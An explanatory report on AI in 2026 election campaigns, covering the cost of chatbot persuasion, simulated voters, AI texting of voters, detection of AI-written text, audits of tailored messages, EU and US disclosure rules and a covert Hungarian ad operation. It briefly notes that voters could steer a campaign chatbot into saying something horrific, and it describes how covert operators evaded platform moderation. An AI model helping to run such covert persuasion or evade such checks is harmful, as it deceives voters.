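*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the published version of the paper puts the range at $48 to $75. In the Meta test without payments, 5 cents of each $3.68 went to running the model. Making the model free would lower the cost of persuading a voter by only $1.

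The estimate for ordinary advertising was $100. Political practitioners told the researchers that unskippable YouTube advertisements had cost about $50 per thousand views in the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents per view. The researchers assumed that a real advertisement would have only 1 percent of the effect it had in the experiment because, unlike people in surveys, people waiting for a video often don't pay attention. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, and dividing 5 cents by 0.0005 gives $100.

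The 1 percent is the lowest estimate from the 12 experts Chen and colleagues consulted. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures. Using the top of Google's price range, $8.10 per thousand views, would lower it further, to a little over $1. Chen and colleagues preferred the low estimate because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They may well be right, since at $7 a voter, $5 million of advertising would persuade about 700,000 voters, and campaigns rarely seem to get results like that.

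The chatbot estimate has the opposite bias, since it assumes that conversations work just as well outside a survey. If they had half the effect, the cost would double to between $96 and $147. For the cost to stay below $100, conversations would have to keep between about half and three quarters of the effect they had in the survey, depending on how the campaign recruits people. The $53 figure includes everyone who wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Counting only people who wrote two or more raises it to about $73.

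Both figures leave out staff time and the cost of making the video or chatbot. A "persuaded voter" is someone who came to support a policy, which may not affect how they vote. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to show which method is cheaper. They also do not account for newer models. In the 2026 benchmark, run by some of the same researchers, conversations had about 1.5 times the effect of an advertisement. If the lasting effect grew by the same factor, the chatbot figures would fall by a third.

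Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary methods are easier to use on a large scale. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the paid invitation and 73 of them sent the chatbot at least two messages. If half of all American adults saw the invitation, the same rate would lead to 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 voters.

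By comparison, the researchers estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000. The chatbot persuades nearly as many voters per 100,000 people reached (44) as the advertisement does (50). The case for advertising is weaker than it sounds if only 1 percent of its effect survives, but overwhelming if 14 percent does. The researchers also suspect that their Meta result is a best case, because people respond more readily to a university than to a campaign.

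### Who gains from cheap simulation

A large campaign gains little by replacing a survey experiment with a simulation. If it spends $5 million on advertising and $45,000 on testing messages, using a $100 simulation instead saves less than 1 percent of the total. The campaign would lose more than that if the simulation led it to choose a message 1 percent less effective than the one the survey experiment would have found.

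A campaign with $50,000 for advertising would not spend $45,000 on a test. Without a simulation, it would choose its messages by guessing or asking a consultant, so the simulation only has to choose better than that. If it does, small campaigns have the most to gain.

Campaigns may gain more from AI that helps deliver their messages to voters. Higher Ground Labs (2026), which invests in campaign technology for Democrats, describes a congressional campaign in California whose two engineers built their own system for canvassing and phone calls. The campaign knocked on more than 500,000 doors and made 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. Higher Ground Labs has an interest in such stories, but delivery is the largest part of a campaign's costs, so savings there matter.

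Groups that want to stay hidden have a different reason to use simulated voters. A foreign government that commissioned a poll or held a focus group in Ohio would have to deal with people who might ask who was paying, but it can question simulated Ohioans without telling anyone there. A model can also supply fluent English and some knowledge of local politics, which the government might otherwise have to hire people for.

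But a foreign government still needs to reach voters, and an advertising account or a network of fake profiles can expose it. It would also have trouble checking the simulation, since it can't easily survey the people it hopes to influence. Published polls and election results are already free. So simulation probably makes a covert campaign easier to plan without making it much more effective. Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media with AI-written posts, which they did not test, might be cheaper than holding conversations.

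### Simulated voters in the midterms

Republicans seem to have used simulated voters more than Democrats in 2026. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that Republican strategists used the simulation company Aaru to build simulated electorates for particular areas. They polled the simulated voters about candidates and President Trump's handling of issues, and used them to predict how real voters would respond to ads.

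Some campaigns also used MiroFish, a program that forecasts public opinion with simulated people. A campaign loads polls and news stories, then asks how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. This closely resembles Simulmatics's simulation of the religious issue, except that MiroFish doesn't use written rules.

The Republicans who spoke to Axios said that Aaru represented local electorates well and was much faster and cheaper than polling. The claims about speed and price are easy to believe, but judging how well Aaru represents an electorate requires comparing its answers with real voters' answers, and the article gives no such comparison. Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate races is better evidence of what simulated voters can do, although it did not test Aaru's system.

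Surveys of campaign workers show that AI use has become routine, but they provide little evidence about simulation, because a consultant who uses a chatbot every day only to shorten emails counts as a daily user. The American Association of Political Consultants found that 64 percent of Republican consultants and 49 percent of Democratic ones used AI daily. Higher Ground Labs cites another survey, reported by The New York Times, in which 87 percent of campaigners and strategists used it daily. Any combined figure for the two groups in the first survey would fall between 49 and 64 percent, so the surveys must have asked different people or asked at different times.

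The difference between the parties is partly due to policy. The Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini. Axios also found Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their jobs.

Some people in the trade doubted that simulated voters should replace research. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion article that Campaigns & Elections published on election day, Allen Porter imagines a campaign manager asking a model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. A reasonable-sounding answer comes within minutes. Porter objects that no voter gave it, and that plausible answers are more dangerous than ridiculous ones because nobody thinks to check them. The low price adds to this danger, since a campaign that can get an answer for a few dollars will find it harder to justify spending $45,000 to check it.

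### Text conversations with voters

Campaigns also used language models to text with voters. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist quoted in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, says a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the model takes over if the voter replies. Convos, which sells this service, launched in 2025 as PubSent, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. It worked on ten campaigns that year and by July 2026 had signed up about half of the hundred or more campaigns it wanted for the midterms.

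The best-documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election of April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a Convos chatbot to contact voters it had identified as undecided. The group told reporters that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The reply rate, about 0.9 percent, was almost the same as the share of people who had a real exchange with the chatbot after seeing the paid invitation on Meta.

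Taylor won easily, and the chatbot can't have had much to do with it. If every conversation had the lasting 5-point effect from the experiments, 10,000 of them would have persuaded about 500 people. Even a 20-point effect, as large as the best immediate results in the 2026 benchmark, would have persuaded only about 2,000.

Vector Political, another seller, reported higher engagement. Its partner Marty Santalucia told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred messages. The two claims are consistent if "conversations" includes only long exchanges and leaves out many short replies, such as requests to stop. These are the company's own counts, and they measure willingness to talk, not persuasion.

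The main saving from these chatbots is in labor. Suppose a campaign pays 3 cents per text and sends 1.1 million, for $33,000, and gets 10,000 conversations. If staff paid $20 an hour spent ten minutes on each, the conversations would cost another $33,000. At the 5 cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid, a model could hold them for about $500, which cuts the total roughly in half. Nearly all of the remaining money pays for the first texts, so better software can't save much more unless more people reply.

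If texting gets cheaper, campaigns will probably send more texts and voters will probably ignore more of them. If the reply rate fell from 1 percent to half a percent, each conversation would cost twice as much, which would cancel the saving in the example. Jessica Alter, the chair of Tech for Campaigns, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns abused it, and that AI is not best used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

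Other objections came from companies that sell texting by human volunteers and so have a commercial reason to object. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win warned that a voter could lead a chatbot into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. The worry is still sensible, because a screenshot of one bad exchange can reach far more people than the chatbot texted.

Chatbots can still seem worth using to a candidate with few volunteers. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to restrict new data centers. He used the chatbots anyway, though he said the decision was probably the most complicated of his campaign. He presented them as a way to make people feel listened to.

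The chatbots also record what voters say, but the replies are a poor substitute for a poll because only 1 percent of people answer political texts, and they are unlikely to resemble the rest. A simulation also covers the people who don't answer, even if it represents them badly.

Defend Our Courts could have tested its chatbot by waiting until people replied, then randomly giving half of them a persuasive chatbot and half a neutral one. If all 10,000 people who replied later answered a survey, the margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. Comparing everyone it texted with a group it left alone would have been far harder. So few people replied that even a 5-point effect on them would shift the average across all recipients by less than 0.05 points. Detecting that would take more than nine million people in each group, and Wisconsin has about six million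 residents.

### The case that AI's effect has been overstated

Skeptics of AI's influence on elections can point out that these conversations reached few people and that sellers of campaign technology have often promised too much. McKelvey noticed in the 2010s that people had been predicting for at least forty years that computers would revolutionize campaigns. He wants readers to ask which AI a seller means and how it differs from the last product called AI.

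Predictions differ on which election will be the first shaped by AI. Higher Ground Labs called the 2026 midterms the "first true AI election". In September, the Democratic strategist Doug Sosnik said it would be 2028, according to *You like Ike. But AI will help campaigns figure how to ensure* (Pazzanese, 2026). At the same event, Sara Fagen, who worked for George W. Bush, predicted that a campaign would eventually press a button and send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns", though probably not by 2028. The experiments on tailoring suggest that campaigns tailored to each person might persuade only slightly better than a single good campaign.

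The midterm results also give the skeptics some support. Republicans had adopted AI faster than Democrats, and Higher Ground Labs warned in June that the gap was a "double whammy" for Democrats, but Republicans did badly in November. Anyone who would have credited a Republican victory to Aaru should count the defeat against it. The evidence is weak, though, because the president's party usually loses ground in midterms and might have done worse without AI.

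The skeptics' argument is strong for 2026 and for campaigns that pay to reach people. It is weaker where voters start the conversation themselves, because the campaign then doesn't have to pay to reach them. Polling presented at the Higher Ground Labs event found that 15 percent of voters planned to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates. If 100 million people voted, that would be 15 million people, compared with the 1.1 million conversations that a nationwide Meta campaign might produce.

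A campaign can influence what those chatbots read, but it does not control what they tell people. Before the California primary in June, chatbots answering questions about the race for governor constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates the researchers tracked had submitted a statement.

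## Who can detect simulated and tailored persuasion

Software can now recognize most long texts written by a language model, but a voter who gets a tailored message usually can't tell what other voters got. Neither the European Union's rules on political advertising nor American state laws on AI in elections require a campaign to reveal the simulated voters it tested the message on. Simulations were just as private in 1960, but the messages were mostly public then and can now be private too.

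| Question | 1960 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reader tell that a machine wrote the message? | People wrote everything | Most readers can't, but software usually can if the text is long |
| Can recipients tell that a campaign targeted them? | There was little targeting to notice | Only if a label or another voter's version reveals it |
| Can outsiders compare all the versions? | Yes, for speeches and broadcasts | Partly for advertisements, hardly ever for texts and chats |
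| Can anyone see the simulation? | Not until insiders talked | Not until insiders talk |

### Readers and machine-written text

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, tested whether British adults would accept a model's imitation of a public figure. They took 520 answers from *Question Time*, a BBC program on which politicians and other guests answer audience questions. For each, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the question and the opening paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article, and asked for about 200 words in that person's style. In June 2024, 948 people rated real and imitated answers without knowing that a model had written any of them.

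Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers, meaning more likely to be something the speaker had said. The difference was 0.55 on a scale where 0 means neither version has an advantage and 1 means the imitation wins every comparison. It fell to 0.28 when participants saw both answers side by side. Participants gave lower ratings to real answers that the researchers had attributed to the wrong speaker, so they did not simply believe everything.

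An imitated answer can seem authentic and still misrepresent the speaker. Herbold and colleagues examined 50 pairs of real and imitated answers that participants had judged different in content, and in 13 of them the model took a different position from the real person. They estimate that this happens in about 13 percent of all the imitations.

The real answers were at a disadvantage, because the guests had improvised them on television and the participants read them as text. The study also did not test whether people can spot AI when they are looking for it, but voters reading a leaflet aren't usually looking for it either. Of the 248 participants who left comments, only seven mentioned suspecting that AI was involved.

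Most people are bad at recognizing AI-written text, even when they are looking for it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarizes six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description. They were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, about the same as chance. In other research, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent.

People who often write with language models are much better at recognizing AI-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), five such people identified 92.7 percent of AI-written articles and mislabeled 3.3 percent of human-written ones as AI. Four people with little or no such experience identified 56.7 percent but mislabeled 52.5 percent, so they were mostly guessing. These groups are tiny, but *Is Human-Like Text Liked by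 Humans?* (2025) also found that frequent users were right 87.6 percent of the time, over about 9,000 examples. A campaign that sends the same AI-written leaflet to thousands of homes will therefore probably reach somebody who recognizes it as AI-written, but if it sends each home a different leaflet, that person can expose only the one they received.

### What software can recognize

Automatic detection of AI-written text has become very good. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, simply asked leading models who had written each of some 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the fully AI-written texts, as many as the commercial detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate overall and cost $27 per thousand documents.

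The low rate of false alarms matters most when AI-written texts are rare. Suppose a researcher checks 100,000 leaflets, of which a model wrote 1,000. A detector that catches 97 percent of the model's leaflets finds 970. If it wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the rest, it adds about 10 false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1 percent, it adds 990, and people wrote more than half of the leaflets it flags.

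Campaign messages that a person wrote and a model then rewrote or polished are common and harder to classify. In a smaller sample of such texts, Gemini 4 Carbon recognized the model's involvement about 79 percent of the time. Also counting texts that a detector labels "mixed" may catch more of them, but it produces more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two commercial detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. For one detector, counting mixed labels and accepting less confident verdicts made false alarms about ten times as common.

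Short messages are also hard to test because they contain so little text. The documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, while a standard text message of 160 characters holds about 30. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) discarded samples below their detector's minimum of 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A long conversation with a chatbot would contain enough text, but someone would first have to provide the transcript.

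Recognizing AI prose also doesn't reveal whether a campaign tailored the message or simulated its readers, since a model can write one leaflet for the whole country and a person can write 480 different ones. Desai and colleagues had models judge who had thought of a text's ideas. When people had written stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 detected this 98 percent of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 30 percent. But even a perfect detector of this kind would miss a typical use of simulated voters, in which a consultant thinks of two slogans, writes both, and uses the simulation only to help choose between them.

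### Whether Ruth knows she was targeted

In 1960, Ruth heard the same speech about religion as everyone else. Kennedy's campaign also answered letters about his Catholicism privately, but those people had written first and knew they were getting a reply. If Ruth receives a leaflet about corn prices today, it could have gone to everyone in Iowa, to Lutheran farmers or only to her, and she may not be able to tell which from the text.

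Clumsy tailoring is easier to notice. In *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026), three models wrote short messages about energy for particular groups, and one message began "Men aged 45–64, pragmatism values results." A campaign would presumably remove a line like that but might miss subtler differences in tone. A reader who sees only one version has nothing to compare it with.

Labels can supply some of the missing information. Under the European Union's regulation on political advertising, a targeted political advertisement must be labeled as targeted. If it appears online and was targeted with personal data, a notice must also describe the groups targeted, the kinds of data used and any use of AI in targeting or delivery. Ruth can then learn why she is seeing the advertisement, but not how it differs from the one her neighbor sees. Knowing about the targeting may not protect her much,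 as Carrella and colleagues found with pop-up warnings.

### Why an audit needs every version

Islam's study compares the versions directly. It covers two genders, four age groups, five American regions and eleven themes, such as patriotism or human health, for a total of 440 combinations. GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1 each wrote one message per combination, or 1,320 in total. These models are now old, but the method works for any model.

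One of the things Islam measured was how certain the messages sounded. If C is the number of confident words in a message, such as "will" or "must", and H is the number of hedges, such as "might", the score is (C − H) ÷ (C + H). A message with three confident words and one hedge scores (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The averages were:

| Model | Messages to women | Messages to men |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 |
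| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 |

All three models hedged more when writing to women, although Islam had asked them to take the same position on energy for both sexes. A reader couldn't detect this from one message, which might be cautious for some other reason. The study measured wording, not persuasion, so women may have found their messages just as convincing as men found theirs. Tailoring added little to persuasion in the large British experiment, so such differences probably matter more for fairness than for votes.

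Islam generated the messages and so could compare all of them. An outsider studying a real campaign has to collect them, and will find it much harder to detect an inconsistency between messages than to find one bad message. Suppose the campaign sends a different message to each of 480 segments, and two of the messages contain promises that contradict each other. An outsider who has collected 20 versions at random has about a 1 in 600 chance of holding both. With half of the versions, the chance is still only 1 in 4.

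Tailored persuasion is even harder to detect in private texts and chats, because no public copy exists. The recipient has a copy, and the campaign or its supplier may have another. Nobody else can collect the conversations that a chatbot held with voters in Wisconsin unless one side shares them. Chatbot conversations also have no fixed set of versions to request, because the model writes each reply in response to what the voter has just typed.

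Outsiders have two partial remedies. They can recruit volunteers to forward the messages they receive, which works best for messages sent to many people. If a campaign's chatbot is open to anyone, they can also question it repeatedly while posing as different voters, as Islam did. This shows how the chatbot would treat Ruth, but not what it told any particular person.

### European rules and the platforms' response

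Ad libraries come closest to a public record of all the versions, but they cover only paid advertising. A European Union regulation meant to make this record more complete has applied in full since October 10, 2025. It requires publishers to name the sponsor of each political advertisement and report how much was spent on it. Online political advertisements and this information must eventually go into a single European repository and stay there for seven years after the advertisements last ran.

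The regulation also restricts who can receive a tailored advertisement. An advertiser may use personal data to target people online only if it collected the data from them and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not profile them using sensitive data, which includes religion and political opinions. A campaign could therefore simulate Protestant farmers but would have trouble targeting them with online advertisements.

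Meta and Google responded by leaving the market. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) blamed "unworkable requirements and legal uncertainties", and Meta stopped delivering such advertisements on October 6, 2025. Google's *An update on political advertising in the European Union* objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably and that nobody had dependable data on every local election in 27 countries. These explanations could be true, and so could the less flattering one in Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA*, that the companies had not built their systems to keep the records a public law requires.

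The EU's political ad repository is so far only a pilot, which opened on October 12, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that taking part is voluntary and that publishers' duties begin only when the full version launches, on a date the Commission has not announced.

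The strictest rules have, for now, left researchers with fewer labeled advertisements to study. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) estimates that German parties and other political groups spent about €14 million on online advertisements in the three months before the 2025 federal election. Before the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, the parties spent effectively nothing. The far-right AfD had accounted for only 2.75 percent of the earlier spending, so Who Targets Me argues that the platforms' withdrawal from political advertising hurt its opponents more. Any effect on votes is speculative, since advertisements persuade few people. It is more certain that researchers have lost a record of the parties' messages, which presumably moved to channels with no archive.

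Some political advertisements kept running without the label. SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* reports that the Hungarian research group Political Capital counted 181 Facebook advertisements placed in January 2026 by 14 candidates of Fidesz, then Hungary's ruling party. Meta had classified only 19 of them as political and removed those. The others avoided explicit party branding.

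### A covert operation and the traces it left

Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) documents a case of hidden persuasion in the same Hungarian campaign. A Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ("dog adventures") ran 121 political advertisements between February 20 and April 10, 2026, to promote five videos, all made with AI.

Meta recognized every advertisement as political and took action against them, often within a day. The page's operators kept republishing the same videos as new advertisements. In 96 percent of cases the replacement appeared the day the previous one ended or the day after, and at one point 17 advertisements for a single video ran at once. Meta's system handled each advertisement separately and apparently never treated the repetition as a reason to stop the page, so the campaign was visible almost continuously for 50 days.

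Investigators detected this operation from repeated videos and dates in Meta's Ad Library, without having to prove that AI had made anything. But the library doesn't show who runs a page, whether an ad expired or Meta removed it, or whether a label disclosed the use of AI.

The other platforms gave outsiders even less information. Political Capital reported to Google 15 advertisements that were much like those Meta had removed. Google removed none and sent no written response. TikTok received a report about 105 accounts that seemed to be acting together and found no violations, but it did not explain how it had checked, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was right.

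Any list of such cases leaves out the operations that nobody noticed. Reports by platforms and AI companies on operations they have shut down have the same bias. Known cases therefore make covert campaigns look clumsier than they are. Kutyakalandok was easy to follow because its operators reused five videos, and an operation with more varied material would have left a weaker pattern.

An independent count can show how much a platform misses. Political Capital's count of 181 Fidesz advertisements, compared with Meta's 19 removals, implies that Meta caught about 10 percent of that group. The figure probably doesn't apply to advertisements in general, but it is far more informative than the number of removals alone. Nobody has a similar count for private conversations or simulations, so we can't infer much about how common such cases are from the lack of known ones.

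Identifying which developer's model wrote a text might help investigators decide whose records to request. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each identified the developer of 98 percent of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but they were right at most 35 percent of the time for eight other developers. Some of these eight release models that anyone can run on their own computer, in which case there may be no company records.

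### American disclosure laws

By 2025, twenty-six American states had passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require campaigns to disclose it, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. Nearly all the laws requiring labels cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake video of an opponent, and most apply only in the 30 to 120 days before an election. A truthful letter that a model wrote for Ruth would usually need no label. In October 2026, Representative Shontel Brown proposed a national rule, but it covers simulated or altered video and audio of candidates, so it would not affect the letter either.

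Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for AI content on the websites, X accounts and emails of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable use rose significantly, and challengers used AI more than incumbents did. Campaigns often did not disclose their use, and much of this nondisclosure was probably legal because the laws are narrow.

The state laws seem to have had little effect on how much AI content campaigns produced. The researchers found at most a modest reduction in federal races and none in state and municipal ones. This is not strong evidence that the laws failed, because they aim to prevent deception, and a law could stop every fake video without changing how many ordinary web pages campaigns write with AI.

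Researchers can also search campaigns' spending reports for payments to AI companies, but a campaign may report its AI software together with other technology, and free tools involve no payment. A simulation that costs $100 would be easy to overlook. Television spending is easier to track because broadcasts are public. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an estimate by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, that sponsors spent nearly $80 million broadcasting advertisements made with AI in the 2026 election cycle.

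### Whether any rule reaches the simulation

The European regulation comes closest, because it defines political advertising to include the "preparation" of a message, whether a campaign pays someone else for the work or does it in-house. A company that tests a party's slogans on simulated voters could arguably be providing a political advertising service. It would then have to keep, for seven years, a record of the service and the amount it charged. Journalists, approved researchers and rival parties could ask to see that record.

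Even on this reading, they would learn only that the party had bought a message test. The regulation's transparency duties don't require anyone to publish the persona prompts, the results or the rejected slogans. The duty to disclose AI applies when it is used to choose who sees an advertisement or to deliver it, so it would not cover a model that only helped choose the words. The restrictions on personal data don't apply to invented voters.

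A party that runs its own simulation has to disclose even less, because the duty to keep records falls on companies that provide services. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) criticizes the official guidance for leaving the treatment of in-house advertising unclear. A regulator might someday interpret the rules more broadly, but for now a campaign has little reason to expect questions about its simulated voters.

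AI companies can see more than regulators can when a campaign uses a model over the internet, because the prompts pass through the companies' computers. They can't see the prompts if the campaign runs a downloaded model on its own computers. A company can forbid certain political uses in its terms of service, but this is hard to enforce because a prompt that asks a simulated voter about corn subsidies looks the same whether it comes from a campaign, a food manufacturer or a political scientist. A ban on writing deceptive messages is easier to enforce, because the forbidden text appears in the model's answer.

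The public therefore still depends on insiders to learn when campaigns use simulated voters. Americans learned about the People Machine because a friend of its founder wrote about it in *Harper's*, and about Republicans' use of Aaru in 2026 because strategists told Axios. In both cases the sources had reason to make the technology sound impressive. Campaigns that used simulated voters and were disappointed or embarrassed have less reason to say so.

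It isn't clear that the law should require more. Campaigns have long kept their polls and focus groups private, as Kennedy did with Harris's surveys, and a rule for simulations alone would regulate a cheap and fairly inaccurate method more strictly than a better one. A complete archive of the messages voters received would be more useful than the persona prompts, because outsiders could use it to find contradictory promises however the campaign had arrived at them.

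### How voters react when they find out

Americans dislike most uses of AI in campaigns, including quite ordinary ones. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, asked 1,199 people in April 2024 about fifteen uses. This table shows some of the results:

| Use of AI | Worried | Call it a violation of norms |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |
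| Targeting voters with data | 56% | 56% |
| Testing messages and researching opinion | 61% | 55% |
| Writing campaign material | 63% | 55% |
| Automating conversations | 68% | 64% |
| Running fake grassroots accounts on social media | 76% | 70% |

Simulated voters belong in the third row. More than half of the respondents thought that such research broke the norms of campaigning, even though it sends no messages to voters. They were more worried about conversations with models, which fits the evidence that models are most persuasive in conversation.

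Disapproval does not seem to hurt parties much. In a later experiment with 4,451 people, some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic or Republican candidates. Supporters of both parties saw their own side's behavior as a greater violation of norms, but did not like their party any less. Independents did not change their opinion of either party. A short description is a weak substitute for weeks of news coverage, so a real scandal could do more damage.

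Reading about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns did make people more hostile to the technology. In another of the experiments, 38 percent of those who had read about deception wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29 percent of those who had read nothing about AI in campaigns. A campaign that deceives voters with AI may therefore do more political damage to AI companies than to itself.

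More than 85 percent of the participants in the *Question Time* study said that anyone using AI in public debate should disclose it. Jungherr and colleagues' results suggest that voters don't punish their own party for deception, so a party would probably lose little support by admitting that it tested a slogan on simulated voters.
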